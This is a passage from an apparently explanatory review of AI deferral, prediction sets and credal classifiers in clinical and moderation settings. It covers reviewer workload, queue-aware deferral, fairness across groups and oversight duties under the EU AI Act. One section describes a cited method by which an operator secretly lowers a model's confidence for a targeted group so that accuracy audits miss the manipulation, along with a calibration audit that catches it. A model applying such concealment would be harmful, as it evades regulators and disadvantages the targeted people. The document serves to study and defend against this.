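In tests with the noisy photographs, every setting that shortened the lists caused some harm, and at the settings with the highest accuracy the harm exceeded a limit of 1%. Nobody can check the assumption about shorter lists directly, because it compares what the same person would have done with two different lists. A weaker assumption about average accuracy can be tested, but it gives only a range for the harm, and that range was often wide.

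*Give Me a Choice* (2024) found that limiting people's options to an AI system's recommendations improved accuracy, saved time and reduced effort, but had less favourable effects on motivation. According to the paper, the gain in accuracy depends heavily on reliable recommendations.

A larger experiment has since extended the idea to sequences of decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game about containing a wildfire. An AI agent scored every possible action, and the program allowed only those that scored close to the best one. People with this restriction did about 30% better than people playing freely, and over 2% better than the agent alone.

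The lists of actions had no coverage guarantee, so narrowing a person's choices can evidently work without one. But to decide how far to narrow them, the designers measured people's scores in a game at many settings, and doing the same in a clinic would mean experimenting on patients. A clinic might instead let doctors leave the list after recording a reason. The experiments did not test this option, which falls between the strict and lenient versions.

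### Telling reviewers that a model has deferred

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used real wildlife conservation data to study how people judge the cases a system defers. They varied whether people learned the model's prediction and whether they learned that the system had deferred, and found that these messages significantly changed people's accuracy. Designers often leave out this effect when they estimate the accuracy of a system that defers, because they combine the model's answers on the cases it keeps with people's unaided answers on the rest.

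The system in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) defers the hardest cases to a person, who sees no list, and computes conformal lists for the others. Removing the hard cases shortens the remaining lists at the same error rate. People who saw lists reported more trust than people who saw single labels, but each group had only 15 members, and Cresswell and colleagues object that the experimenters picked the images by hand.

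The strongest recent evidence comes from *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 259 clinicians in nine US states decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, using case descriptions based on 45 real patients. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a model scored each condition separately. All the clinicians first judged three patients without the model. One group then saw every score. For the other group, the program replaced all the wrong predictions and a few correct ones with the message "the model defers to you".

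The table covers the predictions that the program hid or would have hidden.

| What clinicians saw | Treatment accuracy | Treated when not needed | Not treated when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Mostly wrong predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Deferral message | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to their usual level, but clinicians still missed far more necessary treatments than they did without the model. This increase was statistically significant, although the difference in accuracy between showing the deferral message and using no model was not.

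Clinicians had to confirm beforehand that the message expressed no opinion about the patient. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may still have read it as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the scores still displayed may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had not used such tools before, but by only two among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

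For a yes-or-no question, a credal classifier that returns both labels gives the doctor the same information as this message, so the experiment is the closest available test of an indeterminate answer with two labels. Its results are probably optimistic in one respect, because the program used the true diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction. A real credal classifier would still show the doctor many wrong predictions.

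### Probability intervals

Lists omit information that people need for many decisions. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that the best way to use a conformal list is undefined, because the list doesn't show how credible each label is. With calibrated probabilities, a doctor can weigh the possible errors by how much harm each would do. The researchers add that accuracy, which most of these experiments measure, can be a poor standard for decisions. A doctor who investigates a possible melanoma when psoriasis is more probable may be making a good decision, even if the patient turns out to have psoriasis.

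Probability intervals could supply some of the information that a list of labels leaves out. Suppose a doctor would test for ringworm whenever its probability is above 0.2. The doctor can't tell from the list "eczema, psoriasis or ringworm" whether to test. An interval of 0.25 to 0.30 for ringworm would be enough to decide, while one of 0.05 to 0.60 would show that the program can't determine whether the probability is above 0.2.

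Whether people would use intervals this way is mostly a guess. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) found that showing people a model's uncertainty can improve their decisions. A second experiment compared single probabilities with distributions of probabilities, which one display reduced to a plain range. That range resembles a credal interval, but a doctor with a list of labels would have to compare several overlapping ranges. Hofman and colleagues propose a "credal spider plot", which shows every label's interval in one chart. They offer it as a way to evaluate credal sets, and reading it takes some knowledge. With ten labels, for example, a reader has to know that 0.1 represents a completely even split and check whether every interval includes it.

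### What carries over to credal lists

Credal lists that usually contain the true label should also help people by narrowing their search. But participants in Cresswell and colleagues' experiment were also told how often the lists contained the true label, and they chose a label from the list at almost exactly that rate. A credal classifier has no such figure unless the clinic measures one on held-out cases. The clinic should measure it separately for indeterminate answers, since those are the ones reviewers see. On the data set of 26 letters, for example, the true label was missing from 42.3% of the naive credal classifier's indeterminate answers, so people confined to those lists would have been wrong in those cases.

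The length of a list probably doesn't mean the same thing in credal classification as in conformal prediction. A long conformal list tends to mark a case that people also find hard, but a long credal list indicates that the program has little relevant evidence, even though a dermatologist may have seen the condition many times. Such cases could be ideal to refer, but a reviewer who takes a long list as a sign of difficulty might become less confident for no good reason.

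Human help may not be most valuable where the evidence is weak. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) studies models that first predict features a person can check, such as an irregular border, and then use them to predict the label. Correcting features that were ambiguous in the data improved predictions more than correcting features on which the ensemble disagreed, which is a sign of weak evidence. If the corrections came from recorded values, as is common with such models, they were better than a reviewer could provide, because a person may be no surer than the model about an ambiguous border.

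The method for limiting harm could work with credal lists, because it needs only a setting that adds labels without removing any, and raising s in the imprecise Dirichlet model does that. The clinic could choose the smallest s that meets its limit on harm, but that value might be far from the usual 1 or 2. For the group of marks in which 510 of 1,000 were malignant, for example, the program would return both labels only if s were at least 20. An s chosen this way would reflect how much harm the clinic tolerates, rather than how little it knew before seeing the data.

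## What deferral costs the people and institutions who oversee a system

When a classifier defers, a person has to review the case. Suppose a network of clinics sends its program 10,000 photographs a day, and each review takes four minutes. If the program returns a single label for 91% of them, as the naive credal classifier did in its main experiment, people have to review the other 900, which takes 60 hours. If it returns a single label for only 50%, they have to review 5,000, which takes 333 hours. If each person reviews photographs for six hours a day, the network needs 10 reviewers in the first case and 56 in the second.

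A shift in the data can cause such a jump overnight, because many photographs become unfamiliar at once. Reviewers may also need more than four minutes each, since the photographs are unfamiliar to them too. Suppose the network has staff for 1,200 reviews a day, 300 more than it usually needs, and a new camera lowers determinacy to 50% for five days. After those five days, 19,000 photographs are waiting for review. Even if engineers then fix the program completely, clearing the backlog at 300 a day takes about nine weeks.

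### When nobody is free to review

Patients waiting for review are subject to some default action, whether or not anyone planned it. On each day of the surge, the program refers 5,000 photographs and reviewers reach 1,200. If 5% of the referred marks are malignant and the reviewers pick cases at random, the other 3,800 include 190 malignant marks. Treating all 3,800 as benign would send those 190 patients home, ordering a biopsy for each would mean 3,610 unnecessary biopsies, and asking everyone to wait would delay treatment for the 190. The default action affects more of the referred patients than the reviewers do, so the clinics need to choose it as carefully as they choose the classifier.

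The shortage of reviewers can be far worse than this. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023. If each reviewer worked 160 hours a month and spent one minute on each post, they could read about 0.24% of posts. Public figures on how often deployed systems defer are scarce, but at this scale even a determinacy of 99% would produce four times as many referrals as the reviewers could handle.

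According to Lykouris and Weng, platforms typically send a post to review if its estimated harm falls between two fixed thresholds. But borderline posts are not always the ones worth reviewing. If every post of some kind does the same slight harm, a reviewer will never overturn a decision to remove one. Reviews will correct many more decisions about a kind of post that is harmful on average but harmless half the time. With fixed thresholds, platforms also send the same posts to review however many reviewers are working.

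An alternative rule estimates how much harm the default decision would do over a post's lifetime, and compares this with the number of similar posts already waiting for review. As the queue grows, a post needs a higher expected harm to join it. In a simulation of 500,000 periods, the number of reviewers dropped from nine to two for a fifth of the time. The rule performed close to a theoretical benchmark for that capacity. Five rules that ignored the queue, including one that adjusted to the number of reviewers, did much worse.

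*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes a penalty for waiting when a language model's answers are deferred to experts. In the experiments, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a review 0.25, and each waiting question 0.03 per round. The experts finish a review in 35% of rounds. Without the waiting penalty, the program should defer whenever the model's chance of being right is below 0.75. With it, the paper's formulas give a threshold in the last round of 0.69 if the queue is empty and 0.27 if five questions are waiting, so with the longer queue the best policy releases an answer that has a 30% chance of being right.

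This result follows from the assumed penalties, under which one wrong answer is as bad as 33 rounds of waiting. A missed melanoma would carry a much higher penalty, so the program would keep deferring even with a longer queue. Still, the example shows that the same uncertain answer can go to an expert when the queue is short and straight to the user when it is long.

Deferring less also slows learning, because the program gets feedback on an answer only when an expert reviews it. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a cautious estimate of accuracy at each confidence level, the lowest value reasonably consistent with the reviews so far. This estimate, like a lower probability, is low when evidence is scarce, so the program tends to defer those cases and learn from them. They measured the model's confidence by how many of 20 generated answers agreed. On medical exam questions, the larger of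 two models was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 agreed. A policy that treated the agreement rate as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best version of their method. That policy did much better on mathematics questions, where agreement was more informative. All these results assume that the experts never make mistakes.

Lykouris and Weng found a similar problem in a simulation with two kinds of post. One kind was harmful 95% of the time, but a rule that set aside no reviews for learning never sent these posts to a person, so it never learned to remove them.

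### Matching cases to reviewers

Learning-to-defer methods train a rule to send each case to whoever is more likely to be right, the program or a person. Without workload limits, such a rule could send every case to the best reviewer. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for fraud alerts that limits each analyst's workload per day or over some other period.

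1. Train a classifier on past alerts to estimate the probability of fraud.
2. Train another model to estimate how likely each analyst is to judge a given alert correctly. One analyst's decision per past alert is enough. In both steps, costlier mistakes count for more.
3. For each new batch, estimate the probability of a correct decision for every possible assignment, including automatic approval and automatic rejection.
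4. Use an optimisation program to find the assignments with the highest total probability of being correct, without exceeding anyone's limit.

Assigning alerts as a batch can produce considerably more correct decisions than assigning them one at a time. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one alert. Ana's chances of being right are 0.95 on the first alert and 0.90 on the second, while Ben's are 0.90 and 0.60. A program that handles the alerts one at a time gives the first to Ana and leaves the second to Ben, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Giving the first to Ben and the second to Ana raises the expected number to 1.80.

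Alves and colleagues tested the method on artificial bank account applications modelled on real ones, with nine simulated analysts. In one typical scenario, the average cost per 100 alerts was 3.40, counting a missed fraud as 1. It was 3.63 for an earlier method that assigned alerts one at a time, 4.0 for random assignment and 4.58 for the classifier alone. They report an average cost reduction of 8.4% across six scenarios. But the method was no better than random assignment in the scenario with the fewest alerts and the lowest cost for false alarms. In two scenarios, the estimates of the analysts' accuracy ranked their decisions worse than chance.

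Alves and colleagues warn that the method could also be unfair to analysts, because a highly skilled analyst might receive the hardest alerts and then look worse in performance reviews. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and supply data for retraining. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) points out that most methods with workload limits learn their rule in advance from past data. Retraining matters because these methods' estimates of who is good at what may be out of date once conditions change.

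Reviewers also become less accurate as they tire. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, more than three times the typical workload. They simulated reviewers whose accuracy rises briefly as they warm up and then falls, in one example from 80% to a peak of 95% and then towards 50%. Their program tracks how many cases the reviewer has handled. If the program is right 80% of the time on some kind of case, it should defer while the reviewer is 95% accurate, but not after the reviewer has fallen to 70%. The method was consistently more accurate than earlier ones with the same number of referrals. Because the fatigue was simulated, the size of the gain in a real clinic is uncertain. Still, reviews will probably be less accurate when reviewers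 work extra shifts during a surge.

Trying a stronger model before asking a person can also save reviewers' time. In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) start with a small language model and use 100 labelled examples to calibrate an estimate of whether its answer is right. If the estimate is too uncertain, the question goes to a person. Otherwise, the system gives the answer if it is probably right and passes the question to a larger model if not. If the larger model's estimate is too uncertain, the question goes to a person. On science and medical questions, the cascade was usually more accurate than a single model and cost less.

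If a second model settled 60% of the clinics' 900 daily referrals, reviewers would have 24 hours of work instead of 60. But if it were wrong on 10% of the cases it settled, 54 patients a day would get a wrong answer that no person had checked. This risk is greater when both models were trained on the same records, because the second may give a confident answer about the kind of mark that those records don't include.

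### Which groups wait, and which get wrong answers

People who resemble few past cases will get indeterminate answers more often from a credal classifier that takes the amount of evidence into account. Suppose the clinics' program answers only if a label's lower probability is above 0.9, and uses the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 1. If a common kind of mark has 1,000 past cases and 950 were benign, the lower probability of "benign" is 950/1,001, or about 0.949, so the program answers. If a rarer kind has nine past cases and all were benign, the lower probability is 9/10, which is not above 0.9, so the program refers the patient. If the records include few photographs of dark skin, patients with dark skin will be sent to review more often, even when their marks are no harder to diagnose.

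Whether deferral harms patients depends on how soon their cases are reviewed. A prompt appointment with a dermatologist may be better than the program's answer, but a nine-week wait for one is probably worse.

Programs that abstain based on a network's confidence can also fail small groups by answering when they should defer. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five collections of photographs, X-rays and text. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

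Average accuracy improved on all five datasets as the networks abstained more, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy improved less or got worse. On pairs of sentences, that group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the network abstained on half of all cases, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. On photographs sorted by hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell.

Abstention can lower accuracy because it removes the least confident answers, which in some groups are mostly correct. Suppose a network is right on 60 of 100 patients in a group. If it abstains on the 50 least confident answers, and 40 of those were right, only 20 of the remaining 50 are right, so the group's accuracy drops from 60% to 40%.

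Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group after they trained networks to be about equally accurate across groups. This training requires group labels, which many organisations don't have. A credal set might catch some confident errors, but not if every network used to build it has learned to rely on chest tubes.

The list a reviewer sees can also help some groups more than others. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave 600 people three classification tasks, either with conformal lists or without help. Some lists used one cut-off for everyone, while others used a separate cut-off for each group to equalise label coverage, an approach researchers often recommend as fair.

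The table compares the two versions. Unequal benefit is the ratio of the lists' effect on the odds of a correct answer in the most-helped group to their effect in the least-helped group. A value of 1 means all groups benefited equally.

| Task (groups) | Gap in list length, one cut-off | Gap in list length, separate cut-offs | Unequal benefit, one cut-off | Unequal benefit, separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
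| Occupation from a photograph (age) | 0.75 | 3.16 | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupation from a biography (gender) | 0.03 | 0.43 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Emotion from a voice (gender) | 0.07 | 0.71 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Separate cut-offs for each group made the benefit less equal in all three tasks. The group that was hardest for the model needed longer lists to reach the same label coverage, and people do worse with longer lists. For photographs of older people, lists with one cut-off raised the odds of a correct answer by 8%, while lists with separate cut-offs lowered them by 9%. Neither effect was statistically significant on its own, but the overall pattern was consistent.

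Cresswell and colleagues recommend aiming for similar list lengths across groups instead. This fits their results, but shortening the lists for a difficult group will make more of them omit the true label. With a credal classifier, it would also hide that the program has less evidence about some groups. If the lists are long because evidence is lacking, collecting more data on those groups would shorten them without either drawback.

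### Error rates, refusals and legal duties

A program can have a low error rate because it decides few cases and defers the rest. Suppose a clinic compares two programs on the same 10,000 cases, and its reviewers are wrong on 8% of the cases they receive.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases answered | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors in those answers | 450 (5%) | 10 (1%) |
| Cases sent to reviewers | 1,000 | 9,000 |
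| Reviewers' errors | 80 | 720 |
| Total errors | 530 | 730 |
| Hours of review | 67 | 600 |

Program B's supplier can truthfully advertise an error rate of 1%, although the clinic would make more mistakes with it and need nine times as much review. Counting a list as correct whenever it contains the true label makes the problem worse, because it rewards long lists. A buyer therefore needs to know how often the program returns a single label (its determinacy) and the total errors after review, preferably for each group of patients.

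An operator can also use abstention to turn people away. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender labels their applications "uncertain" and sends them through a slow, demanding review that many will abandon, which leaves few rejections for regulators to see. The paper shows that an operator can lower a model's confidence for a chosen group while barely changing its accuracy, so an audit of accuracy would not detect the manipulation.

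Their proposed audit checks calibration instead. An auditor supplies a set of cases with known outcomes, and the lender runs its model on them. If the model is right 94% of the time on cases where it reports much lower confidence, the audit reveals the gap. In a test on loan data, the targeted group made up about 2% of cases. The average calibration error rose only from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, but the gap at the affected confidence level was 11 points, so the audit checks each level separately. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof lets the lender prove the result without revealing its model.

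For the small loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds per case, or about 70 minutes for 10,000 cases. For a network that predicts age from photographs, it would take an estimated 333 seconds per case, or more than five weeks for 10,000 cases. The audit can also miss the abuse if the auditor's cases include too few people from the targeted group. A bad result doesn't prove bad intent, since models can be poorly calibrated by accident.

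This audit would not carry over directly to credal classifiers, because an interval that is too wide will still contain the observed frequencies, whereas a single probability that is too low will disagree with them. An auditor would also have to check that the operator uses the same s or α for everyone and that wide intervals reflect a real lack of similar cases. Outsiders can also change uncertainty estimates by manipulating inputs, so a sudden rise in referrals is not always caused by a natural shift.

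Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud.

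Neither article sets a maximum workload or says how often a system should defer. A reviewer facing 5,000 cases may have full authority to override the program but no time to use it. Referring uncertain cases does not by itself meet the duty of oversight, which also covers the answers the program gives alone, including confident errors that are never referred to a reviewer.

The clinics could look for such errors by sending reviewers a random sample of 90 answered cases a day. If 45 of the 900 cases sampled over ten days were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a margin of about 1.4 percentage points. Reviewing the sample would take six hours a day, and managers would be most tempted to drop it during a surge, when the program's answers are most likely to have become less reliable.
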